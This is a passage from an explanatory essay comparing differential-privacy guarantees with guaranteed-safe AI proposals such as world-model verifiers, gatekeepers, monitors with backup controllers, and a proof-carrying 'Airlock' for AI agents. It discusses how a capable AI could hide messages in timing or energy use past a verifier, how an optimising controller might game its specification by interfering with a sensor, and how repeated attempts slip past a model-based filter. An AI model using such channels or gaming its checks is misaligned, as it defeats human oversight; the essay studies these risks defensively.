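With the Laplace mechanism, some outputs are already e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on a neighboring one, which is the most the guarantee permits, and rounding can make that ratio infinite. The Lipschitz check compares a margin with a threshold, so a rounding error of a millionth matters only if the two are about a millionth apart. For ordinary networks, they are usually much further apart.

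Randomized smoothing adds noise as a privacy mechanism does, but it passes the noisy image to a classifier instead of publishing the result. Anyone can examine the last digit of a published count for traces of rounding, whereas an ordinary classifier has not been trained to detect them. The same flaw produces a false certificate only if the classifier is built to exploit it.

A company can often choose where its neural network comes from, whereas a hospital has no control over who reads its statistics. If the company trained the network itself, a certificate that ignores rounding is probably still reliable at ordinary distances. If a supplier provides the network and profits when the network passes, the company needs a check that accounts for rounding, and it has to run the network with the precision and arithmetic that the check assumes.

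## What does guaranteed-safe AI assume, and does the comparison hold?

A robustness certificate covers a network's answers to images close to a given image, but not what happens when somebody acts on those answers. *Guaranteed-safe AI* is a family of proposals for proving statements about such consequences, such as that an AI system running a medical device is very unlikely to injure a patient. Such a proof requires assumptions about the patient as well as the software.

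### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that guaranteed-safe AI proposals share. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is an algorithm that checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

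Their formal definition has four parts:

- a policy π, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations and actions
- a world model m, which takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next
- a specification ψ, which assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model
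- a verifier, which computes or estimates ψ(π, m)

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set the doses of Alice's insulin pump. Her blood sugar is 12 millimoles per litre, and a level below 4 is dangerous. According to the world model, one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3, but the model assigns no probabilities within that range. Two units would leave her between 6 and 10, so the verifier allows that dose. Three units could take her down to 3, so the verifier blocks that dose, even though it might have been harmless.

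The model returns a set of distributions because modellers cannot always put a probability on what they do not know. The verifier then checks the worst case in the set. A model is a *sound overapproximation* if it covers everything that can really happen, even if it also covers some things that cannot. But if Alice has just been exercising and each unit lowers her blood sugar by 5, the model of her blood sugar is wrong. Two units then take her from 12 to 2, which is dangerously low, even though the verifier made no mistake.

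Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the grades.

| Component | Low grade | Middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (level 5) |
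| Specification | Human judges' intuitions (level 1) | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties (level 3) | Everything people might want, in every context (level 7) |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests (level 1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (level 6) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (level 10) |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit can be above zero.

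They also show how doubts about the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)^n. A pump that decides every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If q is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of a safe day is only 75%. If q is one in a million, it is 99.97% for a day but 90% for a year. No proof supplies q, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about patients.

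### Proof as the only route

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, AI rewrites these as ordinary programs with safety proofs attached, and hardware runs only those programs. People keep control of the specifications and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. In the 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics".

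Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Anything that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it. A sufficiently capable AI might find that sequence, and a malicious one would use it, so they conclude that only systems with proofs are safe.

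For a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, the first half of this is correct. But a violation can exist without anyone being able to find it. An attacker could in principle guess the key to almost any cipher, and users rely on the search taking too long. For most ciphers, nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. The US Census Bureau's random number generator relied on the same kind of unproven assumption. The cryptographic keys in Tegmark and Omohundro's own hardware would too, so "only path" is too strong even by the standards of their plan.

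The other half of their argument is that a proof rules out violations: "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true of the object the theorem describes. But Mironov's attack on Laplace noise achieved what the theorem had proved impossible, and it did so without superintelligence, because the running programs did not satisfy the theorem's premises.

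Tegmark and Omohundro know that physical devices create this problem. Their open research questions include how to bound the errors made by treating a physical device as a computation, and how to prove that hardware would detect every physically possible attack. These questions are hard, and the claim that harm would be physically impossible depends on the answers.

Both also co-wrote the more cautious paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, which presents guaranteed-safe AI as part of a portfolio and says there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees.

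### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks each output before it takes effect.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to train specialised AI models for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

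Nora Ammann, who has since become director, published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Earlier work gives some grounds for confidence there. In a US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

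Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. The wrong constant in Cryspen's specification shows why such tools matter. Ammann leaves open how much of this work people can hand to AI, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

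### The six premises, compared

The proof for the Laplace mechanism needs six conditions. Most of them have a recognisable counterpart in a proof about Alice's pump.

1. The noise must follow the stated distribution. For the pump, whatever really happens after a dose must follow one of the distributions in the world model. Programmers write their own noise samplers, so OpenDP could make this premise true by switching to discrete noise. Nobody can rewrite Alice's metabolism. The modellers can only widen the range.

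2. The addition must be exact. More generally, the system that the verifier analyses must be the one that runs, down to its rounding errors and its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware underneath.

3. The assumed sensitivity must be a true upper bound. The pump's proof needs a limit on how much one action can change, here a fall of 3 per unit of insulin. The limit for a count follows from what counting means, at least in exact arithmetic. The limit for insulin comes from clinical measurements, which may not include anyone like Alice. A mechanical stop can cap the dose, as a privacy program caps salaries, but it cannot cap her body's response.

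4. The observer must be unable to predict the randomness. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI has no counterpart to this, because a dose can be safe even if everyone knows it in advance. Secrecy matters only for supporting parts, such as the keys that Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-resistant hardware to erase when someone attacks it.

5. The observer must see the output and nothing else. In the formal definition, the AI system likewise affects the world only through the actions that the modellers have listed. Running time, heat and power use are not on the list unless somebody puts them there.

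6. The surrounding code must touch the data only through the mechanism and charge every use to the budget. For the pump, every dose must pass the verifier, and somebody must keep track of the risk that builds up over time. A controller with a second, unchecked connection to the pump would resemble the SmartNoise code that capped the data and then used the uncapped original.

There is already a small dispute over the fifth premise. Critics worry that a capable AI could hide messages or dangerous side effects inside a solution that passes the verifier. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes requiring a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader commented below the post that the AI could also answer some questions faster than others, or use more energy on them.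 Jin and colleagues found the same timing leak in noise samplers. If the AI can delay its reply by any whole number of milliseconds up to a thousand, the delay alone can carry about ten bits. Replying after a fixed time would close the timing channel, as it did for the samplers.

The sixth premise shows a deeper difference. Privacy losses add up, even across operators who never coordinate, but safety has no such general rule. An insulin pump and a system that prescribes other drugs could each meet its specification in a world model that leaves out the other, yet together push the patient's blood sugar too low. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss techniques for splitting a system into components with explicit conditions where they connect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction, so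 engineers cannot yet rely on it the way privacy engineers rely on composition.

Differential privacy also needs no world model. The Laplace theorem holds for every pair of neighbouring tables and every observer, so nobody has to describe the patients or the observers. That is the top grade on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Dwork and her co-authors could achieve it because their definition is narrow and does not cover what happens to Alice after publication. Guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to cover consequences, so it needs a world model.

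That description also has to stay accurate while the AI system acts. Publishing a count doesn't change the table of patients, but a pump changes Alice's condition, and nurses may check her less often once they trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues object to safety testing for a similar reason. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make a good test record obsolete. The objection applies equally to a world model that treats drivers' habits as fixed. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a general criticism of the framework, arguing that checking a fixed policy against a fixed model does not guarantee that the system will avoid settling into harmful behaviour as it interacts with its environment. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often this would happen.

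### Has the problem only moved?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) accepts that verification is useful but objects to the framework: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

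Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson adds that even a perfect set of physical laws would be of little use without detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

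Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. The pump's model needs only a range that contains the truth, not Alice's complete biochemistry. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was too complicated to model in full, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But a safety guarantee would also need a certified limit on the approximation's error, and Ammann acknowledges that this one has none.

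Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down in a world model lets others challenge them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. The privacy libraries went on miscalculating sensitivity for ten years after Mironov's warning, although every statement of the theorem mentions sensitivity.

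A harder problem is that a model broad enough to be sound may not permit anything useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that achieving both is feasible. In the pump example, the original model allows up to 2.67 units of insulin when Alice's blood sugar is 12. If the modellers widen the range to cover exercise, when a unit may lower her blood sugar by 5, the limit falls to 1.6 units. If they also cover rare conditions in which a unit lowers it by 10, the limit falls to 0.8. At some point Alice no longer gets the insulin she needs, which also harms her.

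Allowing for rounding removed more than half of Murray's neural-network certificates for CIFAR-10 photographs but hardly any for handwritten digits. Neither Ammann's optimism nor Hatfield-Dodds's scorn fits both results. How much is lost by making a method sound depends heavily on the case. Rounding is also far easier to bound than the behaviour of people or ecosystems.

### The DNA machine

The sharpest exchange is about machines that synthesise DNA to order, which somebody might use to make a dangerous virus. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that with provably safe infrastructure, such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

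Hatfield-Dodds answered that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that they had meant for a biosafety board, rather than the machine, to work out which sequences are safe and draw up a list of permitted ones. The proof would show only that nobody can make the machine produce anything else.

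A guarantee of that kind looks achievable, except against physical tampering. It is much weaker than the one Hatfield-Dodds criticised, and the 2023 wording does suggest the stronger one. So does an example in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI agent verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. If the machine uses a list instead, the board makes the difficult judgement, and the theorem covers whether the machine follows the list.

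Ammann defends a more ambitious version. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus in. This would avoid simulating a whole body. Ammann concedes that the test would also block some useful gene therapies and is too hard for now. The test would cover only infection, whereas the specification Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also includes toxic substances.

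### Guarantees with a monitor and a backup

Dickson expects guarantees to hold only for short periods, which would make them impractical. Ammann answers with a design that needs only short guarantees. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious controller stands by as a backup. Before each action, a program predicts the next two steps. If the advanced controller would put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over immediately. The proof therefore has to show that the backup can always recover the system, rather than that the advanced controller is safe forever.

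Calculating where rescue is possible also requires a world model, though a smaller one. Insulin keeps working after the pump stops, so a backup that only switches the pump off might act too late. The calculation therefore has to include the insulin already in Alice's body.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts. If Alice's blood sugar falls by 5 after one unit, the model is wrong, and the monitor can hand control to the backup. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but the design still has a use for the monitor because the theorem covers only the case in which the model is right.

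Differential privacy offers no such second chance, so in this respect the comparison makes guaranteed-safe AI look worse than it is. A published count from a leaking program looks like any other count, so a monitor would not detect the leak, and nobody can make a diagnosis private again once it has been revealed. A blood-sugar reading, by contrast, can show that something has gone wrong while there is still time to act. How much a monitor helps depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible and whether anyone can undo it, so it would do little against the release of a virus.

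Some evidence supports using monitors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on AI agents built from language models, found that run-time monitoring was the most mature method and the only one in production use, but that its guarantees cover one step or a few. The review also describes an experiment in which blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to finish tasks safely.

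### Which AI systems would it cover?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools, and that conclusions drawn by treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers would be "completely irrelevant". The second claim is too strong for ordinary image classifiers, because Murray found no false certificates for them at the usual distances, but it is a reasonable warning about networks built to exploit rounding.

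Neither Ammann nor Omohundro wants to verify the parameters of a large model. Omohundro agrees that this is unlikely to be practical for *transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models. In Omohundro's version, the AI can do any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. This avoids having to verify a large network, but it works only for tasks with a formal specification.

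Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Ammann does not think it suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would limit what any rogue AI or criminal could do, and that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the thread gave an estimate.

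They also disagree about whether AI without goals of its own would be enough. Omohundro argues that an AI that only accepts formal problems and returns proven solutions could do whatever people need. Hatfield-Dodds had already argued that a trivial loop would turn such a tool into an agent, since anyone can ask it for the best next action and connect the answer to a robot. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best. Omohundro acknowledges the risk from converted tools and sees it as the reason to secure the infrastructure. That defence works only where the gatekeepers are in place, and Omohundro fears that models small enough for a phone may soon be able to cause harm.

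ARIA's shift towards cybersecurity brings its programme closer to work that both sides accept. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security, but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Other commenters objected that it would at least help contain AI systems and prevent their theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends verification for tasks such as confining an AI agent to approved systems, but states that it cannot remove every risk.

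One of Dickson's objections applies even there. A buyer with a valid proof about a machine still has to know that the proof describes the machine they actually have, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a system, together with hardware that people can trust has not been altered. The 2026 thesis still lists the problem as needing further work.

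### Where safety is harder than privacy

Unlike differential privacy, harm has no agreed definition. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. If the pump gives Alice three units of insulin and she faints, when two would have kept her well, it has harmed her. But whether withholding insulin harms her depends on which default someone chooses. It does if the default is normal health, but it may not if the default is the state of a patient without a pump. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point, and say that applying it to a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

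Evidence supports this difference. The review of 38 studies found that when AI translates safety rules from ordinary language into formal language, the results are usually well-formed but often don't preserve the rules' meaning. Cryspen's faulty specifications show that experts make such mistakes even when a detailed public standard defines what the program should do.

An AI system may also look for the gaps. A noise sampler does not search for ways to leak Alice's diagnosis, and a person, Mironov, had to look for the rounding flaw. An AI system that searches for the best plan a specification allows will tend to find any place where the rules permit something people did not intend. If the hospital rewards the pump's controller for keeping the sensor reading between 4 and 10, a plan that interferes with the sensor might score better than one that treats Alice. Dalrymple and colleagues connect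 this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and cite cases in which AI systems have exploited badly chosen objectives.

A low failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence about failure under a determined search for flaws. Murray's experiment gives the clearest comparison, because false certificates turned up at the usual distances only in the networks altered to exploit rounding. The flaws in Lean's proof checker were also nearly impossible to trigger by accident, but people using AI found several within weeks. People chose the target in these cases, so they do not show how often a deployed system would attack its own verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the record of bridges in favour of engineering models. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade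 once engineers understood the theory better. But this record covers only ordinary use, since wind and traffic do not search for flaws in a bridge's design.

### Where safety is easier than privacy

Strict differential privacy is unusually fragile, since one very rare output can violate it at every ε. Small errors usually weaken a safety limit only slightly. Suppose the hospital accepts a risk of 10 in a million that her blood sugar will fall too low, and the world model has a further 1 in a million chance of being wrong. The total risk is then at most 11 in a million. The looser definition of privacy, which adds δ, behaves in much the same way. The specification can also include a margin. If the verifier requires the predicted level to stay above 5 instead of 4, an error of half a unit still leaves the actual level above 4.

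The slack in Murray's ordinary networks supports this argument for rounding errors, but it has much less support for errors in world models. Nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough without knowing how wrong the model might be, and no verifier can check the 1 in a million figure, which is an estimate about the world.

The evidence that AI makes proofs easier to produce is better. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct in 96% of test problems, up from 68% a year earlier. When they wrote both the code and the proof from a specification, they succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Within a year of that report, AI agents had written lean-zip and its proofs.

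Making proofs easier to produce would reduce a large class of failures, because many of the flaws in encryption and privacy libraries were in ordinary code that no proof covered. But Tegmark's figures all start from a specification that a person has already written, and the Singapore Consensus still describes trustworthy models of the physical world as challenging to construct. An AI that writes flawless proofs could have corrected IBM's sensitivity formula, but its proofs would not account for Alice's run unless somebody had included exercise in the model.

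## What should a guarantee about a deployed AI system state?

A hospital that buys an AI-controlled insulin pump wants to know how likely the pump is to harm Alice. A proof limits the chance of harm only if its premises hold. For the pump itself,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given that all premises hold) + P(premise 1 fails) + … + P(premise n fails).

If all the premises hold, the theorem limits the chance of harm. The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing.

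Suppose the proved limit on the chance of harm is one in a million, and the proof relies on eight premises that each have a 1% chance of failing. The pump's guarantee is then only that the chance of harm is at most 8.0001%. Proving a limit a thousand times lower would reduce this to 8.0000001%. For the premises to add no more risk than the proved limit, each could have at most a one-in-eight-million chance of failing.

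### Why 8% is a worst case

The bound holds even if the premises never fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is false is 7.7%, and if they all fail from the same cause, it is 1%.

The bound also counts every false premise as a harm, though many cause none. If a false premise harms Alice only one time in a thousand, the total risk is at most 81 in a million. Murray's ordinary neural networks had this kind of slack against rounding errors.

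An adversary can look for a false premise in a guarantee and then choose an input for which it matters. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for AI agents whose security depends on a language model. If a model blocks 99% of forbidden requests and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked.

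### Where would the probabilities come from?

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a premise fails, but proving a lower limit takes more tests. To show with 95% confidence that a premise fails in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in eight million runs, the tester needs about 24 million. The test runs also have to resemble real use for these limits to apply to the deployed system.

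*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probabilities while the system is running. Each assumption in a safety proof has a monitor, which uses the system's observations to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A formula then combines the estimates. For Alice's pump, one monitor might estimate a 90% chance that the glucose sensor is accurate, and another a 90% chance that her response to insulin stays within the modelled range. Multiplying them gives an 81% chance that the proof applies.

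Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the two assumptions fail independently. Exercise might both loosen the sensor and change Alice's response, in which case the true figure could be as high as 90%. If the assumptions never fail together, it is 80%. The monitors also have to be *calibrated*, so that an assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 90%. Checking this requires cases where somebody knows whether the assumption held, and many assumptions are hard to observe directly.

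In tests on an underwater vehicle and a car climbing a hill, the combined monitors predicted safety failures better than the individual ones. But the theory assumes that each situation is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which isn't true when an attacker picks the situation.

Some premises do not describe repeated events. If a proof checker has a soundness bug, every hospital that uses that version has the same bug, so a figure of 1% for the chance of a bug expresses somebody's degree of belief. Years of ordinary use would not have predicted the eight soundness fixes that Lean needed in a single month.

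A supplier who added up such guesses and advertised a pump as "92% safe" would be claiming more precision than the evidence supports. It is more useful to give the buyer each premise and the evidence for it.

### The exact property and the exact program

NIST's guidelines are meant to help organisations assess claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person if customers use its software. This promise omits ε, δ and the definition of neighbouring datasets, so a buyer can't tell what the vendor has proved.

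A guarantee should state the unit it protects as well as ε and δ. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft, that two guarantees with the same values can't be directly compared if they protect different units. One hospital might protect everything about a patient at ε = 0.1, while another protects a single visit at ε = 0.1. If Alice has made 20 visits, the second hospital guarantees only ε = 2 for her whole history. Her data could then change an output's probability by a factor of up to 7.4, compared with 1.1 at the first hospital.

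Software can force people to be explicit, as Google's accounting library does about the definition of neighbouring datasets.

The statement must also identify the program, including its version, settings, number format and hardware. For example, IBM's snapping mechanism meets its theorem's premises only if the user has installed an optional package. The organisers of the neural-network verification competition already fix one version of the software for this reason.

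### Premises that somebody could find false

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied how researchers state assumptions about cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots, in which software controls physical equipment. They distinguish an *abstract guarantee*, which is about a model, from an *operational guarantee*, which is about a real system in its surroundings. The connection between them is

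abstract guarantee + assumptions that hold for this model and this system ⇒ operational guarantee.

Researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with several labels. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels and sensing or perception for only 8.5%, although a car that fails to detect an obstacle can crash however good its controller is. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare.

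The survey is weaker evidence about deployed systems. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that authors may have left assumptions out of their papers to save space. An engineering team could also have a full list of assumptions that it never published.

Li and colleagues excluded statements that nothing could show to be false, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". This is a good test for any list of premises. Li and colleagues also contrast vague assumptions about sensors with a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. The makers of Alice's pump could assume that no more than 2 of any 12 consecutive glucose readings are missing, and the pump could check this by counting.

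They also recommend separating two sources of chance: the data that engineers collected beforehand, and what happens in each run. A guarantee then has the form

Pr over data collection [ Pr over runs [the run is safe] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − β.

With α = 0.1% and β = 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that the engineers drew misleading data. If they did not, at least 99.9% of runs are safe. The total chance of an unsafe run is therefore at most 1.1%. A buyer who saw only the 99.9% figure would not know about the risk of misleading data, which is the larger of the two.

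### What the guarantee leaves out

Near and Darais warn that a breach exposing the raw data nullifies a differential privacy guarantee for that dataset. A hospital should therefore state that the theorem covers the published statistics but not the stored table.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) briefly lists what its guarantee for an AI product leaves out. McCann's company, Mashin, runs AI workflows, and the paper proves in Rocq that programs in a formal model of its system can act on the outside world only after permission checks. Users still have to trust that Rocq's kernel and two libraries are sound and that the running software matches the model. The proof does not cover side channels, hardware faults or compromised machines.

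The introduction is less careful, stating that if Rocq accepts the code, "every theorem is correct. Not probably correct. Correct." The paper is dated April 2026, a month after people had found seven ways to prove False in Rocq. Someone who read only the introduction would not learn that the kernel is one of the things they have to trust.

### Proofs that keep up with the code

A proof about one version of a program may not apply to a later version. Mashin's public repository automatically recompiles all the proofs and checks that none contains a step accepted without proof. Cryspen did not automate these checks for the slow modules of its encryption library, and one file in the library listed unchecked proofs as verified.

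Recompiling the proofs shows only that they still hold for the formal model. To compare the model with the running system, McCann wrote a short reference program that follows the specification. He then generated random requests and checked whether the program and the system made the same decisions. The 188th input exposed a permissions bug that ordinary tests had missed. After a fix, seven properties each passed 10,000 random tests.

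At 95% confidence, this means the failure rate for each property is at most about 3 in 10,000 on inputs like those generated. It is good evidence about accidental mistakes, but an attacker would not choose inputs at random.

### A route for reporting flaws

Anyone who discovers that a guarantee rests on a false premise needs to know whom to tell and what will happen next. Casacuberta and colleagues warned the maintainers of privacy libraries before publishing, but a report does not always lead to a repair, as IBM's unchanged Laplace noise shows. A usable guarantee should therefore state who can withdraw it and how users will be told.

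People also need a way to challenge the list of premises. NIST's draft guidelines described "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST asked reviewers whether any hazards were missing and revised the text partly in response to comments.

### A contract that an AI agent must prove it will keep

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a guarantee for AI agents that states its premises unusually clearly. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, lets the passport go only to the consulate, and requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

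The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the *Airlock*. To use a tool, such as the one that books hotels, the agent must supply a proof that the contract's constraints will hold throughout. The Airlock runs the tool only if a checker accepts the proof.

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. It uses a *tool model*, which describes every state that using the tool could lead to. In every situation consistent with what the agent can see, two things must be true:

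- the model allows at least one resulting state
- every resulting state that the model allows satisfies the constraints.

If the agent has committed €900, it can prove that another €900 booking stays within the budget. It can't prove this for a €1,200 booking, because the total could reach €2,100. Without the requirement for at least one resulting state, a request for which a model described no outcomes would pass, because it would be trivially true that all its outcomes were acceptable. The Airlock would then run a tool whose effects nobody had analysed.

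If the main theorem's seven assumptions hold, the formal safety property is true in the world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent is and whatever it requests. The agency's €300 fee is released only if the trip's formal goal had been met when settlement began. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the proofs it needs or that the family will get its trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have published machine-checked proofs in Lean.

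| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only true statements | The checker has a bug like those in Lean's kernel |
| Coverage | The tool models include everything that can happen while a tool runs | A booking service charges a fee that its model leaves out |
| Initialization and control | The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between the agent's actions | The routine waits too long and misses the deadline |
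| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the request whose proof it checked | Somebody alters the request after the check |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records stay true of the world | A record says that a hotel is holding a room after the hotel has cancelled it |
| Adequacy | If the records are true and meet the constraints, the formal safety property holds | The contract caps spending with each of two providers, but the caps add up to more than the budget |
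| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent has its own access to the mailbox |

Execution integrity never holds exactly, because it requires each operation to begin the instant the previous one ends. A real Airlock needs some microseconds between operations, and Ciliberto and colleagues discuss how to allow for such gaps in an appendix. The Census Bureau's pseudo-random generator likewise needed an adjusted theorem.

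Two of the seven assumptions, coverage and fidelity, must hold separately for each of the five tools in the travel contract and for the control routine, which brings the total to 17 claims. The theorem rules out failure if all 17 are true, so the whole risk comes from the chance that at least one is false. If each claim had a 1% chance of being false, the risk would be at most 17%. Nobody has measured these chances, and some of the claims have their own proofs, but the example shows why a buyer should examine the claims the theorem depends on.

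### Who answers for each assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the assumptions in a tree, in which broad claims rest on narrower ones. For each claim, they mark whether the parties prove it, make somebody responsible for it, reduce the risk, or accept the risk.

Paying for a hotel involves all of these. Programmers can prove that the payment tool records every instruction before sending it. The payment provider can take responsibility for accepting only authenticated instructions, and whoever provides the Airlock is responsible for isolation. Checking each reply against the original request reduces the risk of a wrong record. The family and the agency may accept that their formal definition of safety could omit something they care about. These assignments are illustrations, and a real contract would need its own.

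Taking responsibility for a premise doesn't make it true. Ciliberto and colleagues say that a provider's promise to answer for failures does not replace evidence that its service respects the agreed limits. The provider also can't repair every failure the way it can refund an unexpected charge, because a leaked passport can't be made secret again.

The system can also meet the contract as written and still disappoint the family. For example, the contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. It also assumes that the hotel ratings are correct, although they come from an AI model with a fixed prompt. The theorem guarantees a recorded rating of at least 7, but a hotel could write its description to influence the model. If the family wants a guarantee that the hotel is good, they have to trust the model's ratings, so the model is part of the trusted computing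 base. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, even though the Airlock checks every tool call. The contract's confidentiality guarantee therefore has to list that company as a recipient of the information.

The paper's subtitle, "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break", is stronger than the theorem because it leaves out the theorem's seven assumptions. The paper also doesn't test whether agents can find proofs quickly enough or whether people can write contracts that match their intentions. Ciliberto and colleagues note that such a test should count completed tasks as well as violations, since an Airlock that rejected every request would never break a contract.

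### Who will read the list?

A family booking a holiday will not study 17 technical claims. Warnings can get lost even among programmers. SmartNoise SQL, for example, enabled its underlying libraries' unsafe noise by default.

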